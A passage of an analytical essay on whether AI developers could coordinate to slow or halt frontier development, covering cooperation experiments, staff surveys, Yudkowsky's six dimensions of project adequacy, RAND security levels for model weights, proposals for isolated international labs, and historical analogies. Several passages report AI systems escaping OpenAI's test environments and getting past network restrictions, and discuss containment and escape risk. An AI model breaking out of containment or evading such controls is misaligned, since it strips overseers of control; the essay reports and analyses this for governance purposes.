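| Tavoni | Equal wealth, no announcements | 5 of 10 |
| Tavoni | Equal wealth, announcements | 7 of 10 |
| Tavoni | Unequal wealth, no announcements | 2 of 10 |
| Tavoni | Unequal wealth, announcements | 6 of 10 |

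Each row covers only ten groups, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. But announcements seem to have helped most where the players were unequal, as AI developers and countries are.

The players in both experiments knew exactly how much was enough to prevent disaster. In 2012 Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg varied how much players knew, using groups of ten. When players knew the threshold for disaster, they nearly always avoided it, and uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be made little difference. When they knew only that the threshold lay somewhere within a wide range, cooperation collapsed. Barrett and Dannenberg explain that a known threshold creates a coordination game, since one player's failure to contribute can bring disaster on everybody, including that player. With an uncertain threshold, each player's contribution changes the odds of disaster only slightly,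 so the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

This is discouraging for AI, because nobody knows which level of capability would be catastrophic. Pachocki's proposed limit would give developers a definite number to agree on, but Barrett and Dannenberg's players could also agree on a target. They then gave too little to reach it, because narrowly missing it did not make disaster certain. A shared limit on AI would therefore probably need some penalty for crossing it.

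### Numbers, rules and penalties

People often cooperate more than self-interest predicts. In *Unrewarded Cooperation*, Konovalov, Luzyanin and Popov (2025) designed a game in which cooperating paid no more than defecting, and participants still cooperated. Neither misplaced optimism about the other players nor collusion explained this, so some participants probably cared about the others' earnings. But cooperation fell when the researchers changed the payoffs, so such goodwill may not withstand the billions of dollars at stake in AI.

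Many people cooperate only if others do. In a 2001 experiment, Urs Fischbacher and colleagues asked 44 students how much they would give to a common pot for each average amount the others might give. About half gave more as the others gave more, and about a third gave nothing regardless of what the others gave. Even the students who gave more when others did usually gave slightly less than the others' average, which helps explain why cooperation in repeated games tends to decay.

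In prisoner's dilemma experiments, Martinez Martinez and Normann found less cooperation in larger groups, which they attribute to players being less sure what the others will do. In Armstrong's model, the race also becomes more dangerous as teams join, but for a different reason. Martinez Martinez and Normann also found that cooperation fell sharply when players could choose how much to cooperate, rather than only whether to. This suggests that developers might find it easier to keep an agreement to halt a particular kind of training than one to slow down somewhat, since each could interpret "somewhat" in its own favour.

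Companies decide as groups, and the voting rule can affect what they do. Sauermann (2014) compared individuals with groups in a game where players could pay towards a shared benefit. Groups that decided by majority paid about as much as individuals, while groups that needed unanimity paid significantly less. Similarly, a board might rarely order a costly halt to AI development if every director had to consent.

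Penalties can reverse the decay of cooperation. In 2000 Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter let players see each other's contributions to a shared fund and pay to reduce the earnings of anyone they chose. In groups that stayed together, contributions rose over ten rounds until about four-fifths of players were giving everything they had, whereas without penalties most players ended up giving little or nothing. However, these players could see who had given too little and punish them at once. Developers cannot yet see whether a rival has kept a promise about its internal research, and they have no lawful way to punish a rival that breaks one.

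### What AI researchers and staff say

In October 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in leading AI journals. About 15% responded, 2,778 in all. The survey asked which speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress. Respondents were split almost evenly between slower and faster progress, although more than a third of them put the chance of human extinction or a similarly bad outcome at 10% or more.

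Those answers are three years old, and probably few of the respondents worked for a frontier developer. Researchers who worry about AI may have been more willing to reply, or may already have left the field.

The best evidence of what frontier staff think is the "Pacing the Frontier" statement of July 2026, but it is a petition rather than a survey, so it leaves out the views of the thousands who did not sign. The number of anonymous signatories suggests that some feared for their careers. Signatories did not necessarily want a halt. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, writes that most of them want AI to advance at least as fast as the statement's opponents do, and want to avoid only a far more extreme acceleration. Some employees went further in November, telling Axios anonymously that training should stop.

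In January 2026 Demis Hassabis told an interviewer at Davos that he thought he would support a pause if every other company and country paused too. Anthropic has made a similar conditional offer. These statements resemble the answers of Fischbacher's students, but the students knew that the experimenter might hold them to what they wrote. In September, Martin argued in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely despite its leaders' warnings.

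John List and Craig Gallet reviewed 29 studies in 2001 and found that people said they would pay about three times as much for something, on average, as they actually paid. Nobody has made that comparison for pausing AI, but staff who say they would support a long pause have an obvious reason to change their minds if their shares would lose their value.

No representative survey of frontier developers' staff on this question appears to be public. One would be easy to run, since Anthropic has already polled its research staff about their productivity. An independent pollster could ask staff at several companies, in confidence, whether they would accept a six-month halt if their closest rivals verifiably did the same, and whether they would stay if only their own company halted. A board could then estimate how many people it would lose by ordering a halt. OpenAI's directors seem not to have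 known how many they would lose by dismissing Altman.

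## What a developer would need before it could be trusted to hold back

A developer would have to do more than keep enough staff through a halt. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the most explicit list of requirements in November 2017, after an AI researcher asked him what a good project to build AGI would look like. His answer, later published as *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022), rates a project on six scales that run from "token" to "adequate" and sometimes higher. He thought a researcher who wanted to serve the common good had no project to join.

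### Holding a system without using it

Yudkowsky expects the first careful project to spend at least a year with a system that nobody yet knows how to use safely and that could destroy the world if somebody removed its safeguards. *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, the transcript of a 2021 online chat, describes the system in this period as one that becomes more capable as its owners give it more computing power, but that they cannot turn up very far without killing everyone. In this scenario, other groups are between three months and two years behind while the owners work on the problem.

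On this view, it would not help to refuse to build the system, because somebody less careful would build it instead, or to lock it away for good, because rivals would soon have their own. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, explains in the comments on the 2017 document that the project would wait so that it could use its lead to make a limited system safe enough for one task, preventing anyone else from destroying the world with AGI. Yudkowsky's placeholder for such a task is melting the world's graphics processors with tiny self-replicating machines. He says he would not actually do this and mentions it only to show how drastic the step would have to be.

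The project must therefore have the capability, decline to use it, and keep it from everyone else. None of the governments discussed earlier had to do all three for long. Sweden stopped before it had a bomb, and South Africa could make itself safer by dismantling its bombs. Yudkowsky's project would have to hold on to its system while rivals came closer to building their own, which would give its leaders a new reason to hurry every month.

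Theft would make matters worse, because every new holder would also have to show restraint. In the 2021 chat, Yudkowsky imagines the Chinese, Russian and French intelligence services all stealing the code. China and Russia sensibly decide not to run it, but France gives it to three French companies, and everybody dies. His scenario is an example of the unilateralist's curse with very few actors.

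### The six dimensions

| Dimension | What "adequate" requires |
|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Everyone in charge, including the whole board, understands how dangerous and difficult alignment is |
| Research closure | Everyone accepts secrecy, and staff learn only what they need to know |
| Operational security | A major government could not steal the code unnoticed without an unusual effort |
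| Commitment to the common good | Leaders and staff explicitly aim to benefit everyone and put avoiding catastrophe first |
| Alignment mindset | An expert in how AI can go wrong leads the technical work and can get any precaution adopted |
| Resources | The project is two years ahead of everyone else |

Under Yudkowsky's test for trustworthy command, an adequate board would not object if the technical leaders had prepared to erase the disks in case it suddenly decided to publish the AI. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which the board restrains managers. It protects against a reckless board, but technical leaders with so much power could also defy a cautious one. OpenAI's board could do little without its staff's cooperation in 2023, when it fired Sam Altman and he was reinstated within days after most employees threatened to quit.

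Yudkowsky argues that a project has to start keeping its research secret early, because if it waits until AGI is obviously close, nearly everything a rival needs will already be public. He also doubts that a company can keep a secret that 150 employees know, because some will chat about it over a beer and others may copy it once a crisis begins. Researchers now earn status and pay by publishing, so he wants companies to let them work in small closed groups and still win promotion for results that nobody outside sees.

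To serve the common good, he asks the project to make a long-term commitment to something like "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer. In the short term, the project's leaders should not do everything that seems to them like a good idea. An adequate alignment mindset also requires modest aims. The project would build the least capable AI that could do the necessary task, write down every assumption its safety depends on, and keep checking that each is still true.

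Operational security shows how far apart the levels are. A project reaches the token level by keeping strangers out of its building. At the improving level, it encrypts its files, has staff on secret work sign confidentiality agreements, and could stop an amateur from stealing the code. To be adequate, it must screen all its staff as a government does for security clearances, and keep the code off commercial cloud services, in a guarded server room with no connection to outside networks. The excellent level is military-grade protection, but Yudkowsky thinks that trying to get it would probably backfire, because only a state can provide it and he doubts that a state-run project would have trustworthy command or serve the common good.

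When two projects merge, their money, chips and researchers add up, but the merged project tends to meet the other requirements only as well as the worse of the two did. If one partner keeps its methods secret and the other talks freely, both partners' methods will leak. A thief can target whichever partner has weaker security, and a careless executive who joins the shared leadership can overrule careful ones. Armstrong and colleagues suggested mergers because a race with fewer teams is usually safer, but a careful team that merges with a careless one may lose the qualities that made it trustworthy. Keeping the careful team's work in a closed section of the new company would reduce that danger if the new leadership respected the boundary.

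### How well developers protect their models

Outsiders can check two of the six dimensions at least roughly, including security. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) identified 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff, and defined five levels of protection.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login; restricted access |
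| 2 | Professional hackers trying their luck | Weights stored only on servers; monitoring of copies |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard; two independent layers of defence |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage; hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four layers |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely separate network; supervised access for everyone; eight layers |

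The hardware limit at level 4 works because frontier models are large. If a model's weights fill two terabytes and data can leave the storage system at no more than one megabyte a second, copying them all takes about 23 days, which gives guards time to notice. Some experts RAND interviewed thought the limit extremely useful, while others thought it ineffective and a serious obstacle to legitimate work. They disagreed even more about the top levels. Some believed that level 3 measures would stop anyone, while others believed that nothing could seriously hinder a leading state's most important operations.

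Yudkowsky's adequate security is close to level 4, since he wants to stop governments' routine thefts but accepts that an exceptional effort might succeed. Frontier developers are below that. In *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated in May 2025 that most were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on level 4. She co-leads a task force of about 40 people that is trying to make level 5 possible. A year and a half later, security reviews placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3, according to two unnamed people cited in a Financial Times story. That is how Faisal (2026) summarises the story in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, but Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, summarises it as placing both companies below level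 3.

Even level 3 may now offer less protection than it did in 2024. RAND defined the levels by what different attackers could do, and AI is making weaker attackers more capable. In September 2026 Anthropic said that lone operators could now run hacking campaigns that used to require a state (Riley, 2026, *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns*). A company's level can therefore fall even if its security stays the same.

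Level 5 was not achievable when RAND wrote, and RAND thought companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. It did not think off-the-shelf products and standard practice could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Thiergart was unsure whether a developer at level 5 could run its model for customers at all. Withholding a model from the public would help, because a model with no customers can sit on a separate network, but the model would then earn nothing towards the cost of guarding it.

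A developer has to keep its model from being stolen and from escaping on its own. Yudkowsky's security dimension deals mainly with spies, but in 2026 systems broke out of OpenAI's test environments without human help. Thiergart wants developers to treat AI models as a new kind of insider threat. She doubts that any design could contain a superintelligent system indefinitely, though strong containment could delay its escape.

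Research methods are harder to protect than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to RAND's first study, defines five similar levels for research closure. With enough chips and engineers, a thief who learns a training method can build many models, rather than the single model that stolen weights provide. Experts at a RAND workshop pointed out that some of the most important ideas in AI are simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call. The main defence is to divide the work so that few people know a whole method. At the top two levels, staff would work in isolated, shielded buildings and accept limits on travel and on whom they talk to.

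Thiergart thinks that dividing information as strictly as American secret programmes do would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. Government vetting is too slow for them, many of their technical staff are not US citizens, and hardly any frontier engineers want to move to a data centre in the desert. Her objection is strongest for a company that is still racing. A company that had decided to wait could accept slower work, but it would already need the buildings and vetting, which can take years to prepare.

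### How far ahead the leaders are

Outsiders can also check a developer's lead. In his summary, Yudkowsky asks for at least a year over less careful projects, and his detailed scale requires two years for an adequate rating. Both are far longer than the roughly four months that separated the ten best models of late 2025. On Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, Mythos Preview was also about four months ahead of a model that OpenAI was already selling. Unreleased models could make the real gaps larger or smaller, but no public evidence suggests that any developer is a year ahead of its closest competitor.

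No developer could easily gain the missing time. By the catch-up formula given earlier, a developer that stopped would need 8 to 36 times its closest rival's computing power to stay ahead for two years. In 2017, Yudkowsky thought DeepMind was the only obvious candidate for such a lead. Anyone else would have to overtake it, merge with it, or persuade it to publish less.

A developer also keeps its lead only while its security holds. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, argues that the theft of an AI able to do research by itself would leave American companies with no lead to use for safety. A developer that planned to use a two-year lead for safety work could lose most of it overnight, perhaps without noticing. The essay mentions that in July 2026 Hacktron, a cybersecurity start-up, broke into OpenAI by taking over two employees' accounts. Copying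 a frontier model's weights is much harder than reading a company's code, though, and a thief would still need a great many chips to run the model.

Rivals can also shorten a developer's lead without breaking into its systems. Townsend (2026) reports in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* that, according to three US agencies, Chinese companies are training their own models on the answers of American ones, a technique called distillation. Withholding a model also protects the lead, because outsiders cannot distil a model they cannot use.

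In 2022 Bensinger did not think any AGI project was "anywhere near adequacy" on all six dimensions. That still appears to be true of security and lead.

### Who decides that a project is competent?

Outsiders would find the other dimensions much harder to judge, particularly the alignment mindset. Yudkowsky says that getting it right essentially means trusting him or his colleague Nate Soares, with a qualification about Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. He reasons that people who lack a skill cannot recognise it in others, so an executive who understands little about alignment cannot tell useful worry from empty statements about safety. That is a real problem, but a test that only two or three people can apply is of little use to a government or to anyone who doubts their judgement. Yudkowsky admits that he has no instructions that work without particular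 people, and calls this "the real killer".

Part of the requirement is that a project write down its safety assumptions and test them, which an inspector could check without relying on anyone's reputation. When OpenAI's research model escaped in September 2026, the company could see which assumption had failed because it had stated it in its safety case.

Governments have the same trouble judging experts. Yudkowsky guessed that the US National Security Agency could assemble an "improving" level of resources if it entered the field. A commenter called lc replied that the agency does well at tasks such as breaking into a particular router because even a manager with no technical knowledge can tell whether the work succeeded. In AI research, lc wrote, a barely competent person could repeatedly pass off failure as a breakthrough.

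### Secrecy, power and the race

Another commenter, CronoDAS, objected that secrecy breeds groupthink, and that each additional person who understands a project can warn it against doing something stupid. Secrecy suppressed one such warning when Joseph Rotblat silently left the Manhattan Project. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, Toh (2026) makes a related argument about public oversight, that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors as well as releases. Bensinger answers that an adequate project would probably want to announce that it was adequate, so that researchers and funders would join it rather than a competitor. That would make the project's existence public, but outsiders would still need a way to check the claim. Inspectors with full access could check it, but they may be unable to publish their best evidence, as METR found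 at Anthropic.

Secrecy also fails when people leave. A commenter called Ofer pointed out that researchers can quit and use what they have learned at a competitor or their own company, as the founders of Character.AI did after leaving Google. Dividing up the research would limit what each person could take, but people who left together could still combine what they knew.

A project that could stop everyone else from building AGI would have enormous power. In the comments, Mitchell Porter compares it to a world government whose members would constantly be tempted to use their AI for other purposes, and he expects it to be unstable. Bensinger agrees that the danger is serious but thinks facing it is better than letting humanity die out. He adds that superintelligence would create more than enough wealth for everyone, so whoever acted first would gain little by taking a larger share. The operators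 could then spend years debating the long-term future with the rest of the world before doing anything irreversible.

That reply works only if the operators are committed to the common good, which is among the hardest of the six dimensions to verify. People also want power for reasons other than wealth. Bensinger says he would be pessimistic about any group inclined to give in to these temptations, but he offers no way to identify such a group in advance.

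The remaining objection is that a project trying to get two years ahead has to move faster than everyone else, which makes the others hurry. Any frontier developer can tell itself that it is the careful one. Yudkowsky's account of the field supports this worry. He believed that DeepMind had been trying to build a decisive lead until Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, "started an openness fad and an arms race". He advises against starting new projects, since almost any new one will lack the right mindset. He recommends gathering good researchers in a project that already meets the conditions, though in 2017 he knew of none that did.

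### From a better project to a ban

Yudkowsky's hopes for a careful project had faded by 2021. He did not think that even a handful of cooperating projects could, within two years, make an AI safe enough to stop the next group. Bensinger reported in 2022 that Yudkowsky and Soares considered their past alignment research a failure and knew of no new direction promising enough to pursue themselves. If they are right, even a perfectly disciplined project with a dangerous system would have no safe way to use it before others caught up.

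He was also sceptical of the alternatives at the time. When somebody in the 2021 chat suggested stirring up public fear of AI research, he asked what the point of a delay of three months or two years would be "if we all die at the end". He thought the fear might lead to a government project, which he expected to be harder to improve than DeepMind.

He and Soares now want governments to ban the work everywhere, including in their own laboratories. In the online supplement to their book, *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?* calls for treaties that bar both states and companies from building superintelligence. It argues that such a ban would add little to governments' power, because they already ban dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons. Enforcement need not intrude much on ordinary life, because the most advanced AI still requires huge numbers of specialised chips and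 a lot of electricity. If chips and methods keep improving, a laptop might be enough to build it in ten years, so waiting would make a ban harder to enforce.

If a ban held, no developer would have to possess a dangerous system and refrain from using it. No project would need a two-year lead, and there would be no finished weights to steal. But Yudkowsky's question about the purpose of a delay would remain. Somebody would have to use the time to learn how to make such systems safe. If that research revealed how to build them, the researchers would still need research closure, tight security and leaders others could trust.

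## Isolated, secure research institutions for work over decades

Several writers have proposed doing that research in an isolated laboratory. Governments would gather experts there, give them as long as they need to make AI safe, and forbid everyone else to build anything comparable. The laboratory would have no customers or rivals, so it would not need to hurry.

### The island and its relatives

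In *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, the technology investor Ian Hogarth (2023) described a simple version of the idea, a thought experiment called "The Island". Experts would try to build superhuman AI in a facility with no connection to outside networks. Trying to build it anywhere else would be illegal, and nothing could leave the island for sale until it was provably safe. Hogarth, who owned a small stake in Anthropic, said he would support turning the AI companies into a body like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, to remove the profit motive from dangerous research.

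Six months later, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a fuller version in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. A treaty open to every country would create the consortium, with a laboratory in a neutral place such as Singapore. Scientists would work in separate compartments, let the consortium monitor their private lives, and face prison for leaking secrets. After leaving, they could not work on similar projects elsewhere. They would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to build equally capable ones that they could prove safe. They would move on to more capable models slowly, and only after succeeding. If they could not prove safety, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. *Taking control* (2023) adopts this design and adds that the consortium should help to prevent illegal projects elsewhere.

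*A Narrow Path* starts with national laws that would ban building superintelligence for 20 years. International institutions would then keep those laws from collapsing, and scientists would use the time to learn how to build AI that people can control. The plan includes an international laboratory called GUARD. One reader suggested that GUARD sell shares and subscriptions so that the industry would accept it more readily. Selling these would bring back the investors and customers that the design is supposed to remove.

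Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, prefers several laboratories to one. In a 2023 article in the *Journal of Democracy*, he proposed a network of secure non-profit laboratories, overseen by many countries, to study safe AI and defences against AI that escapes control. If one laboratory went wrong, the others could respond. Hausenloy and colleagues would accept a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, but they warn that a network would be harder to secure and control than a single laboratory.

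Yudkowsky put a single global project at the top of his scale for resources, on a level he labelled "unrealistic". It would have orders of magnitude more computing power and researchers than anyone else, would not answer to Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin or the UN Security Council, and could take ten or more extra years. He advised against trying to create it because he thought the attempt would probably produce another reckless competitor. He also feared that if the project did learn to control its AI, the people in charge would use it to cause suffering on an enormous scale.

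Yudkowsky has also written fiction about a civilisation, dath ilan, that manages it. In passages collected in *How dath ilan coordinates around solving AI alignment*, its leaders secretly decide that about a fifth of the world's smartest people should pretend to burn out or retire and join a hidden project under maximum security. The work goes on for generations. To give the project time, the government slows or halts several technologies and introduces far more electronic surveillance than anyone had considered before, at first without telling even the 324 Representatives why. Because this is fiction, it isn't evidence that the plan is feasible, but it illustrates how much Yudkowsky thinks success would require.

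| Proposal | Who owns it | What it may build | Time allowed | What stops others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Island | An intergovernmental body | Superhuman AI, for sale only once provably safe | Until there is proof | A general ban |
| MAGIC | Member states, under a treaty | Models it can prove safe, then slowly stronger ones | No limit | A cap on training runs; chip controls |
| GUARD | States, by international agreement | AI under human control | A ban of at least 20 years | National laws, then a treaty |
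| Bengio's network | Non-profit laboratories with international oversight | Safe AI; defences against rogue AI | No limit | Regulation |
| Single global project | Nobody who would misuse it | The least dangerous AI that can do the job | Ten or more extra years | "Something", unspecified |
| Dath ilan (fiction) | A secret branch of government | Aligned AI | Generations | Surveillance; halted technologies |

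Many people call for a "CERN for AI", but they mean different things by it. GCSP's *CERN for AI* asks whether the aim is to train frontier models, build useful applications or do safety research, and whether to use one site or a network. Demis Hassabis has long hoped that developers would take the last steps towards AGI together in such a body. Chatham House describes an open organisation that would coordinate safety research. European campaigners mostly want to catch up with the United States, and a laboratory built for that purpose would add a competitor to the race. Centre for Future Generations' *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* asks for about 200,000 Nvidia superchips so that Europe can match the leading private companies, and CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026) appeals to technological sovereignty.

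CERN is a poor model for an isolated, secure institution because its founding convention requires it to publish its results and avoid military work, and American laboratories competed with it for decades. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, thinks the main obstacle to a CERN for AI is that nobody has a detailed plan that fits the interests of companies and states. *A CERN for AI is a distraction, push for an IAEA instead* argues that the versions that would help, such as pausing and merging all the companies, are probably unrealistic, and proposes starting with a treaty on red lines and a body of inspectors.

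### Why the laboratory needs a ban outside it

A laboratory that waits for proof of safety has in effect stopped competing, so it can do its job only if nobody else is competing either. Hausenloy and colleagues would therefore ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations outside the consortium. Cloud companies, which already record the size of the runs they host, would enforce the limit, and member states would control chip exports. The limit would fall as methods improved.

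If the computing power needed for a given capability kept halving every eight months, the limit on computing power would have to halve 15 times in ten years and 30 times in twenty. After ten years, it would be about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, which a single Nvidia H100 chip can do in a working day. After twenty, it would be about 10¹⁵, which the same chip can do in a second. Progress would surely slow down well before that, especially under a ban. But governments could not keep a ban going for decades just by watching data centres, as a reader of *A Narrow Path* also objected, and they would have to stop people from improving the methods.

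Carlsmith doubts that this could work for decades. Political leaders change, countries can pull out of agreements, and a surveillance system able to detect every secret research project would itself be frightening. In any case, he expects the easiest safety gains to come early.

Yudkowsky and Soares want more time because they think people need to become more intelligent before they can solve the problem. Carlsmith estimates that this would take more than a decade. Researchers would have to work out the biology and create the enhanced people, who would then have to do the research. Copying a human brain into a computer might eventually give faster results, but he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on that. The case for an institution lasting decades is therefore strongest for those who, like Yudkowsky and Soares, think today's researchers cannot solve the problem.

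If the ban fails, the laboratory has to hurry or let others overtake it. Carlsmith accepts that the laboratory's safety standards might then have to change. Changing them may be sensible, but it would give the staff the same excuse for rushing that companies have now.

Leaks could make the laboratory itself a danger. Yudkowsky guessed that somebody who obtained a careful project's main ideas could build a lethal system with a tenth of the labour. Even safety research could help such a person. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that the consortium might learn to get the same capability from smaller opaque models, which it could constrain more easily. Outsiders could use the same methods to make the largest models much more powerful. The consortium would therefore vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists from member states.

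Governments would also have to be willing to act against anyone who broke the ban. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Yudkowsky said that even a handful of major governments could not stop others from building AGI if those governments were unwilling to start nuclear wars over it. Carlsmith suggests that countries could build approved data centres where other countries could destroy them if cooperation broke down.

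Two proposals from 2025 would set up joint AI projects without first securing a worldwide ban. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, want the United States and China to back the world's best AI laboratory together. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would start with a pilot project among the United States and its allies, enlarge it, absorb the remaining projects, and seek agreements with adversaries last. Until outsiders joined, either project would have to stay ahead of them, so it could not stop work for ten years.

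### Los Alamos

The American military hid the Manhattan Project from the American public but not from the Soviet Union. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the project as evidence that secrets can stay secret, because the military hid its nature from 1942 to 1946 while employing up to 130,000 people. But the Soviet Union had at least four spies at Los Alamos alone, and Stalin already knew about the bomb when President Truman hinted to him in July 1945 that he had a powerful new weapon.

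The most damaging of the four, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, worked on the theory of the plutonium bomb and gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of it in June 1945. He confessed in 1950. The public did not learn about another of the spies, Theodore Hall, until the 1990s, or about Oscar Seborer until 2019. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely copied the American design. Historians commonly estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years, which is as long as the lead Yudkowsky wanted for a careful AI project.

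Fuchs came to Los Alamos with a British team, and the Americans relied on Britain's assurance that he was trustworthy. An international AI laboratory would have to rely on similar assurances from many governments, some of which would want to place spies in it.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted each worker to know only what his or her own job required. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, persuaded him to let its scientists discuss the whole project, including at a weekly meeting, because they would solve problems faster. This also gave the Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs a better view of the design. A laboratory for AI safety would face the same choice between restricting information and sharing it. Sharing would let a spy learn more, but staff who know only their own part cannot easily notice that somebody else's safety assumption is wrong.

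### Soviet closed cities

From 1946 the Soviet Union built ten closed cities for its nuclear weapons programme. The cities did not appear on public maps, had guarded fences, and eventually housed around 700,000 people. The government kept experts there for four decades by giving them good housing, schools and food. In *Plutopia* (2013), the historian Kate Brown describes how residents of one of them, Ozersk, chose to keep their fence after the Cold War. People can therefore tolerate isolation, and even choose it, when life inside is better than life outside. But frontier AI researchers already earn far more than most people, so a government would have much less to offer them.

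Secrecy also protected the people who ran the cities badly. In September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at the plutonium plant next to Ozersk. The authorities moved more than 10,000 people out of the contaminated area over the next two years, but did not publicly admit the accident until 1989. A sealed AI laboratory could also hide its accidents, so it would need inspectors who could report them to someone outside.

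The closed cities also depended on one government's money. After the Soviet Union collapsed, their laboratories often could not pay wages. In October 1996 Vladimir Nechai, who directed one of the two main weapons laboratories, killed himself after months of failing to find money for his staff. Western governments feared that unpaid weapons scientists would sell their skills, and helped to set up a centre in Moscow that paid them to do civilian research. *Article IX* of the draft treaty that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* traces this centre to an American programme begun in 1991. Anyone who gathers the world's experts in dangerous AI in one place should plan from the start for a loss of funding.

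### Containment laboratories and the last smallpox

Biologists have long experience of containing dangerous pathogens, yet pathogens have repeatedly escaped from their laboratories. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, caught smallpox while working one floor above a smallpox laboratory. She was the last person known to have died of the disease, and nobody established how the virus reached her. The SARS virus infected researchers in Singapore and Taipei in 2003 and in Beijing in 2004. In Beijing it spread beyond the laboratory, and nine people fell ill, one of whom died. Investigators suspected that staff had taken virus they believed to be dead into a less secure room. In 2007 foot-and-mouth disease escaped from the Pirbright site in England, probably through a leaking drain.

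These accidents stayed small because health officials could trace contacts or kill infected cattle, so they are a warning about how likely an escape is rather than how much damage it could do. A laboratory with a 1% chance of an escape each year has about a 26% chance of at least one over thirty years (1 − 0.99³⁰). To bring that down to 1%, it would have to cut the yearly risk to about one in 3,000. Unlike a virus, an AI system can also look for a way out, as OpenAI's research model did when it got past the network restrictions.

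The custody of the smallpox virus after the disease's eradication is the closest real example of the proposed institutions. Countries destroyed their stocks or handed them over, and since the mid-1980s only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, have been allowed to keep the virus. The World Health Organization (WHO) inspects both every two years, and an international committee reviews proposals for research on the virus. Two rival powers have held a potential weapon under outside supervision for about forty years, with no known escape from either laboratory.

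However, the arrangement has shown most of the weaknesses one would expect. The Soviet Union secretly prepared smallpox as a weapon while it was one of the custodians. In 2014 American officials found six forgotten vials of the virus, dating from the 1950s, in a storeroom near Washington. The WHO's members agreed in 1996 to destroy the last stocks in 1999, but they postponed the date, and both laboratories still have them. The synthesis of horsepox from mail-order DNA showed that a monopoly on samples may no longer prevent others from making smallpox.

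Keeping smallpox in a freezer is also much easier than what the AI proposals require. Nobody earns billions of dollars from owning the virus, and its custodians do not have to improve it, whereas the scientists in an AI laboratory would be making their system more capable year after year.

### Keeping skills, staff and purpose

An institution can lose the ability to do the work it was set up for. In the 2000s the American nuclear weapons programme needed more of a secret material codenamed Fogbank, which it had last made in the 1980s. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the programme had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left. Relearning the process cost $69 million and delayed the refurbishment of a warhead by a year. The engineers eventually discovered that the original material had worked because of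 an impurity whose importance nobody had known.

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed American bomb designers and argued in 1995 that much of the designers' skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it by working together and cannot fully write it down. They suggested that if designers stopped practising, the world could partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons, contrary to the claim that anyone who has built a weapon can always build it again. It would be good if an AI laboratory's staff forgot how to build dangerous systems, but very bad if they forgot why an earlier design had been unsafe.

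Regular practice can preserve skills for a very long time. Japanese carpenters have rebuilt the main shrine at Ise roughly every twenty years since 690, completing the 62nd rebuilding in 2013, which lets older carpenters teach younger ones by working with them. Even this tradition lapsed for more than 120 years during the wars of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries. An AI laboratory could do the same by having new staff repeat old safety tests and rebuild earlier systems, though each rebuilding would also train more people to make those systems.

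Recruitment would get harder over time. The first staff might join because of the danger, but their successors would grow up in a world where the catastrophe had not happened. Hausenloy and colleagues hope that exclusive access to computing power will attract the best people, but it would also attract those who most want to build powerful AI, just as jobs at frontier developers do today. The ban on similar work after leaving would deter some people from joining and others from leaving, which could fill the laboratory with staff who have no alternative to continuing.

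The institution's purpose could also drift. The United States founded Los Alamos in 1943 to build an atomic bomb before Germany did, and the laboratory still designs nuclear weapons more than eighty years later. MAGIC would first produce scientific breakthroughs, perhaps including a cure for cancer, which all member states would share. Those results would help to keep governments funding it, but each success would also give them a reason to ask for more. A director who reported ten years of careful waiting would have trouble competing for money with one who promised another cure.

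### When the owner overrules the experts

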